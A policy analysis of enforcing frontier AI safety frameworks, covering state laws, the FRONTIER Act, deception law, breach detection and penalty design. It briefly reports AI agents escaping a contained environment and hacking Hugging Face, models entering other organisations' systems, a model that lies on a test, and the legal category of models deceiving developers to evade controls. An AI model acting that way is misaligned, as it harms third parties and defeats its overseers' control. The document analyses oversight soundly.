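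Legislators in California and New York also removed from their bills a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, who might have exposed weak frameworks. In New York, they did so after fierce opposition. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, SB 315.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

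Consumer-protection law can reach some broken promises without any new legislation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a deception case has three elements:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled.
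3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

In July 2000 the commission used this law to sue Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart's privacy policy specifically promised never to share customers' personal information with a third party, but when the company failed, it offered its customer list for sale. A parent could reasonably take "never" to include bankruptcy. The promise was material because it could affect whether a parent handed over a family's details. The commission agreed to a settlement that restricted who could buy the list. State officials objected to any sale, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid to have the list destroyed.

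No law had required Toysmart to make its promise, so the case is a useful precedent for voluntary commitments. A similar case against an AI developer would be fairly simple if, for example, a signatory of the White House accord falsely told customers in January 2027 that it had hired an external auditor. Suing a signatory for failing to set up its board committee would be much harder, because the companies promised only to "aim" to do so by the end of that month. The accord's requirement that controls work "as intended" would be just as hard to enforce.

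Materiality could also be a problem. Toysmart's promise protected the people who relied on it, whereas many AI safety promises protect third parties, such as the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026. A developer could argue that its customers choose models for their price and quality and would have bought the product regardless of its safety promises. The commission would then need evidence that safety claims affect purchases, which should be easier to find where the developer used those claims to win business from banks or hospitals.

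SB 53 avoids part of this problem by prohibiting false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework, without requiring the state to show that a consumer relied on them.

Deception law covers what a company has said, so signing a commitment exposes a developer to legal claims that a silent competitor avoids. A non-signatory is liable only for its own public statements. Microsoft, for instance, could face a case over its published safety framework but not over an accord it never joined. Stronger enforcement could therefore lead careful lawyers to make promises vaguer or advise against making them.

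Section 5 also bans unfair practices, whether or not the company has made a promise. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the commission could use this ban against poor data security. But the commission must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. That is difficult to show when a developer has skipped safety tests but its model has not yet hurt anyone.

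Only the commission can enforce Section 5, and it chooses which cases to bring. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which often let customers sue too.

### Contracts and testing agreements

A promise can be enforced as a contract when each side gives the other something and both intend to be legally bound. The White House accord doesn't look like a contract, since the government promised nothing in return and Trump called it only "morally binding".

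Testing agreements come closer. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before public release. Microsoft agreed to this even though it stayed out of the accord, so separate agreements with each company can reach a developer that refuses a joint pledge. They can also be more precise, for instance by naming the model and how many days testers have with it.

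Even so, a contract binds only the developers that agree to it. Amazon and Meta are missing from CSIS's list, and CAISI has no legal authority to make them join. Normally only the parties can enforce an agreement, so the public, which bears the danger, generally has no claim. A government that sues for breach may recover little, because damages usually compensate for loss, and a testing agency loses little money when a developer withholds a model.

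Business customers may have more success. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer in the contract to follow its own safety framework, and can cancel the contract if the developer doesn't. This works on any developer that wants the bank's business, whether or not the developer has signed a public commitment.

### A national standard: the FRONTIER Act

Contracts and deception suits do not reach developers that choose to promise nothing. State laws apply to every developer above the threshold but let each one set its own standard. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was an attempt to solve both problems with one federal law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), but Congress has not passed it.

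The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and adds duties as developers grow:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. This category covers firms with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.
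- A very large frontier developer must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. This category starts above $5 billion of revenue and at $10 billion of AI spending over the same period.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the auditor to a teacher who checks that a student has written a complete essay, and the verification organisation to one who judges whether the essay's arguments are sound. An auditor could pass the illustrative developer's two-week framework if the developer ran the two weeks of tests, but a verification organisation would have to decide whether two weeks was enough.

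That developer, with $50 billion of yearly revenue, would be in the top category if it had spent $10 billion on AI in three years. A smaller competitor with an equally dangerous model might need only the auditor. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and stay out of the top category because it had little revenue, so he would count a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. He also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

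The bill gives the verification organisation a vague standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill sets no maximum for that risk. An assessor who believes a model will cure major diseases could accept a considerable chance of disaster, while another could refuse on the same evidence.

Regulations could make the standard firmer. An under secretary of commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would review them every year. Developers' frameworks would have to meet these requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The minimums would therefore be the main protection against a weak framework at a developer too small to need a verification organisation. The bill lists the subjects the minimums must address but lets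 the under secretary decide how strict they are. The US attorney general would enforce the duties in court, and state attorneys general who opted into the scheme could do so too.

By December 2026 Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, had revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills then before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations and lets the government block dangerous models. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill, though Trahan said they were still talking.

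Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

### What happens to state law

The fight over these bills has been largely about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that in November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, and a month later issued an executive order on a national AI policy. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose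 laws the administration considered onerous. It didn't repeal SB 53 or RAISE.

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Laws that apply to businesses in general would also have survived, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

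More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that Congress should reject the draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, he called it by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

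The July bill limits preemption to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States would keep their general consumer-protection laws, so they could still sue over deceptive safety claims.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could exempt SB 53 and RAISE, which already exist, and King describes the clause as covering new state laws. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets in its summary, and a ban on enforcing laws makes more sense if it covers laws that states have already passed. A court might have to settle the question.

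In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the federal duty to publish a framework starts a year after enactment, but the preemption clause specifies no delay. If the clause covers existing laws, SB 53's framework duty could lapse up to a year before the federal one starts. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal equivalent begins.

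The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act don't override stronger state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to meet both the federal rules and any stricter state rules.

The main state laws are so far more alike than contradictory. A developer can meet both a 72-hour reporting deadline and a 15-day one by reporting within 72 hours. Supporters of preemption still have a reasonable point about duplication. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* for a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulation, and King adds that contradictory state rules could force a company to build separate products. The argument for overriding state laws would be stronger if states began to demand incompatible tests.

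Small changes in a federal definition can also weaken a state rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's list of critical safety incidents omitted a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which state law includes. The July bill put the incident back. If the June draft had become law, states would have had trouble restoring it for three years.

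### Comparing the routes

| Route | Does it bind non-signatories? | Strength of the standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, above the computing and revenue thresholds | Legally binding, but each developer writes its own framework | SB 53 took effect three months after signature; RAISE starts in January 2027 |
| Deception law | Only for their own public claims | As strong as the promise, and weak if the promise is vague | Available now, but a case usually follows a breach |
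| Testing agreements and other contracts | Only if they agree to one | Can be precise, but the parties set the terms | As fast as the parties can negotiate |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, with more duties for larger firms | Federal minimums for frameworks, and outside judgement of the largest firms' safeguards | Not law; framework duty starts a year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Yes | No binding federal safety standards, but stronger state laws survive | Not law |

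A regulator can negotiate testing agreements and bring deception cases now, without waiting for Congress, while state laws bind the large developers that have refused to make any commitments. None of these measures stops a developer from choosing a weak standard, so legislation still has to set a minimum.

### Whether to start from the industry's own frameworks

Laws that build on what companies already do have the practical advantage that they can pass. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same state senator. All nine sets of rules that CSIS compared included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk. Firms that already do these things have less reason to fight a law that requires them, and the signatories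 of the White House accord have said that codifying their steps may make sense.

Supporters also argue that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". King prefers to let licensed assessors compete to develop better methods. He expects developers to avoid assessors known to be slow or incompetent. Developers might also avoid strict assessors, since they choose and pay their own. The July bill is meant to prevent this by letting the government revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor approved turns out to be unsafe.

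The argument against basing a law on industry practice is that the practice is poor. CSIS welcomes the agreement it found but calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another scorecard, on the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers C or worse. A law based on these practices could certify a careless firm as compliant without requiring it to change. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar flaw.

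A weak first standard is still worth having if the regulator has the power to strengthen it and a deadline for doing so. If the regulator required at least six weeks of safety work, the illustrative developer could save only about $0.9 billion by writing the weakest lawful framework, compared with $2.3 billion under its two-week version. The regulator could start with a minimum that careful firms already meet and raise it as testing improves.

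The July bill's annual review would allow framework requirements to change, but its ban on new state obligations would leave the pace of change entirely to federal officials. If the under secretary did nothing, no state could add an audit rule or demand more disclosure. States' freedom to add such rules is useful, as Illinois showed by adopting mandatory outside evaluation after California and New York had dropped it.

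## Detect breaches and set penalties that outweigh the gain

A legal duty to follow a safety framework deters cheating only if the regulator can detect breaches and punish them heavily enough. The illustrative developer gains $3 billion by skipping two months of safety work. If the regulator punishes 30% of firms that cheat and 2% of honest firms, the penalty must be about $10.7 billion to deter cheating. The fines in current AI laws are far smaller.

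Evidence of a breach can come from public documents, incident reports, whistleblowers, outside auditors and evaluators who work inside the company. Sources with more access to the company reveal more, but a regulator usually needs legal authority or the company's cooperation to use them.

### Public documents

The easiest check is to compare what a developer has published with what it promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents from before the end of 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

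The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Both groups of signatories had had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. They also point out that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models.

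These scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to conduct. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on guarding model weights, but some of them may have had good security that they sensibly kept private. A regulator that fined all eleven would probably have punished some companies that had kept their commitment. The scores can also be too high. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically earned the points for marking AI-generated content. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

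Public documents are more useful when a developer has published a limit that anyone can check. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. The framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

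A case involving Google was harder to judge. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Google may well have kept its promise, but outsiders couldn't tell because it hadn't published the additional evaluations.

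The first alleged breach of SB 53 also dates from February 2026. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating should have triggered the misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rules before releasing the model (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

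If California had fined OpenAI and a court had then found the wording of OpenAI's framework ambiguous, the fine would have been a false sanction. A regulator could prevent such disputes by requiring developers to ask for a ruling before they rely on a favourable reading of their own framework.

Developers can also make breaches rare by promising less, and better detection doesn't help with that. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

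### Incident reports

Developers must report some failures that would otherwise stay inside the company. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
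- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of the categories this way while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The narrow definition mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A regulator learns a great deal from failures in which nobody dies, because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. California could close this gap by requiring developers to report whenever a model enters another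 organisation's systems without authorisation.

Even a broad duty to report incidents would miss breaches that cause none, such as when a developer skips its tests and the model turns out to be harmless. Outsiders also can't check the reports that developers do file, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records law and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and calls for stronger outside evaluation.

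A regulator could wrongly punish a developer by treating an accident as proof of a breach, since a developer can carefully follow a good framework and still have an accident. It could also wrongly conclude that a developer reported an incident late. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and early warnings usually look clearer in hindsight.

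### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal deliberate cheating, such as a manager's order to skip a test or rewrite its results. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

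These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is a little strong, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has some protection when reporting that the company broke its framework, but less when reporting a serious danger that involves no violation. Such dangers are likely when the framework commits the company to little.

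Whistleblowers are least useful when only a few loyal people know about the breach. Some are also mistaken, for example because they saw a test cancelled and didn't know that another team had run it. A regulator should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to inspect the company, but not punish anyone on the report alone.

### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to test records could have settled the dispute over Deep Think by checking which tests Google ran and on which model. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, so this kind of evidence should soon be more common.

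But an auditor sees mainly what the company provides, and can check it only against the standard that applies. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Financial auditing avoids this problem by having an independent board write the rules, under the oversight of a federal regulator. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that developers hire government-accredited auditors. The regulator would review the auditors' reports, and could conduct its own audit if the system was especially dangerous or the reports contained suspicious discrepancies.

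Vague standards are the most likely cause of false sanctions here. In the study of the White House commitments, two researchers independently scored every company using the same criteria. They disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, or about 24%, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. Auditors deciding whether a company's controls work "as intended" will face the same problem. A regulator should impose fines only for breaches of requirements precise enough for two competent auditors to reach the same answer.

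### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at a company for months with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in autumn 2026 and has begun working with such evaluators, as its chief executive explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei also wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing.

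People inside a company can notice things that never reach an auditor's file. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. If a company did, its paperwork would look normal, and only someone who had watched the staff argue about the results would know they had been pressed to reach a particular answer.

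Embedded evaluators can still miss work that a company does on separate machines or in a team they never visit. They may also become friendly with the people they monitor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, moves them between plants partly for this reason. The arrangement is so far voluntary at AI companies, so a company could end it when it became inconvenient unless a law gave evaluators a right to stay.

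Evaluators who work close to the research could cause a company to be wrongly sanctioned. They would see researchers speculate, disagree and throw away bad early results, and could mistake any of this for concealment. The company should have a chance to explain a finding before the evaluator sends it to the regulator, unless the warning would let it destroy evidence.

### From a suspicion to a finding

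Several weak sources can together detect a useful share of breaches. If each of the five sources independently exposed 7% of breaches and wrongly implicated an honest firm 0.4% of the time, together they would expose about 30% of breaches and wrongly implicate an honest firm about 2% of the time. These are the rates in the running example. Real sources overlap, because a company that hides a breach from its auditor has probably hidden it from the public too, so each source would have to be somewhat better than this to reach the same combined rates.

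With the figures above, a regulator would be making a serious mistake if it required two sources to agree before acting, even to avoid false sanctions. It would catch only about 4% of cheats, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise to about $71 billion.

The regulator would do better to treat any one source as a reason to inspect. Suppose an inspection confirms 95% of real breaches and clears 90% of the honest firms that a source has wrongly implicated. The regulator then punishes about 29% of cheats and 0.2% of honest firms. The necessary penalty stays close to $10.5 billion, but an honest firm's expected loss from false sanctions drops from about $210 million to about $20 million, which would give honest developers much less reason to stay out of the scheme.

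Deeper access helps mainly by reducing the penalty needed to outweigh the gain from a breach. If embedded evaluators exposed 45% of breaches instead of 7%, the five sources together would expose almost 60%, and the necessary penalty would fall by about half.

### What current laws can charge

The table compares the largest fines in three AI laws with the penalty needed to deter the illustrative developer. The last column shows how much safety work would be unprofitable to skip under each fine, at the original rates of 30% and 2%. The $3 billion gain is assumed to build up evenly over 60 days, or $50 million a day.

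| Law | Maximum fine | For a developer with $50 billion of revenue | Share of the $10.7 billion needed | Safety work it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.01% | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.03% | About 24 minutes |
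| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1.5 billion | 14% | About 8 days |

The New York amounts come from the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European amounts come from a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini in WSGR Data Advisor. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement.

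Better detection alone can't make any of these fines a deterrent. Even if the EU's regulator caught every cheat and never punished an honest firm, the developer in the example would pay $1.5 billion and still be $1.5 billion better off. To deter this breach, the fine would need to be at least 6% of turnover with perfect detection, and about 21% with the example's detection rates.

Both American laws originally proposed higher fines. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly, and legislators cut it to $1 million. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The cuts make little difference for a company of this size, since even a $30 million fine would have outweighed the gain from skipping only about four hours of safety work.

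SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a two-month breach as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $60 million. Reaching $10.7 billion would take more than 10,000 violations.

California's older Unfair Competition Law could cost a developer more. It allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on this basis, for misleading claims about pelvic mesh implants. A developer that made false safety claims to 4.3 million customers could in theory face $10.7 billion in penalties, although a judge would probably impose less. The law would apply only to deception, so a developer that skipped its tests and said nothing about them might escape these penalties.

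Besides the legal fine, a developer might lose customers, staff and investors, and face private lawsuits. These losses could easily exceed $1 million, so SB 53 may deter some breaches by making them public. But the losses depend on how angry people are, and a regulator can't rely on them when the new model is popular.

### Time off the market

A stop order halts the training, release or sale of a model, so it costs a developer much more than any current fine. If each month off the market costs the illustrative developer $1.5 billion, a stop order alone would have to last about 7.1 months to deter the breach, or about 6.1 months if combined with the EU's maximum fine.

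A month's delay costs the developer the same $1.5 billion whether it comes from safety work or from a stop order, so the length of the order doesn't need to depend on the company's size. The order has to last as long as the skipped work divided by the gap between the two punishment rates. For two months of skipped work, that is 7.1 months with a gap of 0.28, or about 3.4 months if better evidence widened the gap to 0.58. A legislator could set the length in law as a multiple of the skipped work and wouldn't have to revise it as the industry grew.

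The EU comes closest to having this power. In serious cases the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The order would affect only European sales. If the developer earned a quarter of its revenue there, each month of the order would cost it about $0.4 billion, and even with the maximum fine added, the order would have to last more than two years to outweigh the gain. SB 53 itself gives California only civil penalties.

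Long orders have practical problems too. The developer would probably have a successor ready before a seven-month order expired. An order that named only one model would then cost the developer much less than $1.5 billion a month, so it has to cover successors until they pass the tests the developer skipped. Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model would also suffer, and would press the regulator to lift the order. The regulator could reduce this pressure by letting existing customers keep an older, tested version while it blocked sales of the new one.

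### A ladder of responses

Few breaches justify keeping a developer off the market for months. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when a firm fails to cooperate. In their pyramid of measures, most cases end near the base, with advice or a warning, and very few reach the top, where the regulator can put the firm out of business. The regulator returns to milder measures when the firm puts things right. In their view, persuasion works best when the firm knows severe sanctions are available, because it has a good reason to settle the matter early.

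The EU AI Office has adopted a similar order. It prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and may turn to its formal powers if the dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns. These powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, let it demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

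California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A nuisance claim can succeed without a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines one, and a court that finds a nuisance can order the company to end it.

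A regulator of frontier developers could use the following steps.

| Response | What triggers it | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An unclear requirement or a small gap in a published document | It explains its reading and can ask for a written ruling |
| Warning with a deadline | A confirmed breach that brought little gain and little danger, such as a late report | It replies in writing before the warning becomes public |
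| Demand for records and access | An ignored warning, a credible whistleblower or an unexplained incident | It asks a court to narrow the demand |
| Corrective order | An inspection confirms that the developer didn't follow its framework | It appeals to a tribunal, and meanwhile carries out the order |
| Fine and confiscation of gains | A deliberate, repeated or profitable breach | It gets a hearing before the decision and a full review by a court afterwards |
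| Stop order | A severe danger that a corrective order can't remove, or open defiance of one | It gets a hearing within days, and a judge has to renew the order |

Where developers need a licence, losing it would come above the stop order.

Starting gently can undermine deterrence. An enforcement pyramid suits a regulator that deals with the same firms many times over small matters, whereas a developer may gain $3 billion from one early release. If the regulator let half the firms it found in breach off with a warning, the chance of a penalty would fall from 30% to 15% for cheats and from 2% to 1% for honest firms, and the necessary penalty would double to about $21 billion. The regulator should choose its first step according to how deliberate, profitable and dangerous the breach was. It can start with dialogue if a developer misread a deadline, but should go straight to a fine if a developer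 knowingly skipped its tests to beat a rival, even for a first offence.

The opposite danger is that the regulator never escalates. If every case ends in another dialogue, developers will soon stop taking the dialogues seriously. Fixed deadlines help because the regulator must then either escalate or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Appeal rights should be stronger where a wrongful penalty would do more harm. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission has to send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to win a penalty in court, so the developer gets a hearing before it pays anything.

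Stop orders need different treatment, because waiting for a trial could defeat their purpose. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets federal inspectors immediately close a surface mine that endangers the public, partly because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise issue a two-week stop order and ask a judge to extend it. A mistaken order would then cost the illustrative developer about $0.7 billion, far less than waiting months for an appeal would.

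### Confiscating the gain

A fixed fine deters less as the rewards for cheating grow. A regulator can avoid this by confiscating whatever the developer gained from the breach. If the gain from an early release rises from $3 billion to $5 billion, the penalty rises with it.

Confiscating the gain isn't enough by itself. A developer with a 30% chance of losing its $3 billion gain expects to lose only $0.9 billion, so cheating is still profitable. The regulator has to take a multiple of the gain, about 3.6 times in this example, or combine confiscation with a fine. Confiscation plus the EU's maximum fine comes to $4.5 billion, which would deter the breach if the gap between the two punishment rates were at least 67 percentage points.

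American regulators would need clear authority from Congress to do this. In 2020 the Supreme Court limited the sums that the Securities and Exchange Commission can recover in court to a wrongdoer's net profits. The following year it ruled that the Federal Trade Commission couldn't recover money through its power to seek injunctions. The gain is also hard to measure, because nobody knows what the developer would have earned if it had released the model two months later.

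The Federal Trade Commission can also take away part of the gain directly by ordering a company to delete a model. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial-recognition models that the company had built with photos from customers it had misled. Deleting a frontier model would remove a lead that is hard to value in dollars. Deletion would be excessive if the developer could make the model safe by completing the tests it skipped, so a regulator should reserve it for models that the developer can't make safe or had no right to train.

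### Holding executives responsible

Penalties for individuals reach the people whose decisions led to a breach, while a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders. An executive who ordered an early release may already have collected a bonus for it, and may have left by the time the regulator finds out.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. A similar AI law could require the executive who approves a release to certify that the company has completed every test in its framework. SB 53 already bans materially false statements about a large developer's compliance, but its penalties apply to the company, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

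Personal liability could also lead executives to avoid learning about problems, or to make a junior safety officer sign instead. The law should therefore place the duty on whoever has the power to release the model, and require that person to ask for the test results. It should punish only knowing or reckless falsehoods, because capable people will refuse the job if they can be punished for honest mistakes.

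### Developers that cannot pay

A fine can't take more than a company has. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion trains a model as dangerous as the illustrative developer's. At the usual detection rates, the threat of losing everything deters it only from breaches that would gain it less than about $0.56 billion. Fines are even less of a deterrent to a start-up that expects to go bankrupt without a successful release, because it has almost nothing to lose.

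SB 53 goes further and exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its civil penalties, though they still have to report critical safety incidents. The European rules are harsher on small firms. The €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover for any company that turns over less than €500 million, and is 30% for one that turns over €50 million.

Stop orders work better than fines against a developer with little money, because they remove the danger whether or not it can pay. A regulator can also make a parent company or controlling investor liable, or require a deposit or insurance before training begins. It should ensure that a stop order still applies to the model if the developer goes bankrupt. Otherwise creditors could sell the weights, as Toysmart tried to sell its customer list, and the buyer could release them.

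### The effect on reporting

Heavy penalties may discourage developers from reporting their own failures. An incident report can show that a company ignored its framework, and SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using the report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The maximum fine is $1 million both for hiding an incident and for the breach that caused it. A company that would lose $10.7 billion by reporting an incident has a strong reason to hide it, and regulators would then learn less about the most serious failures.

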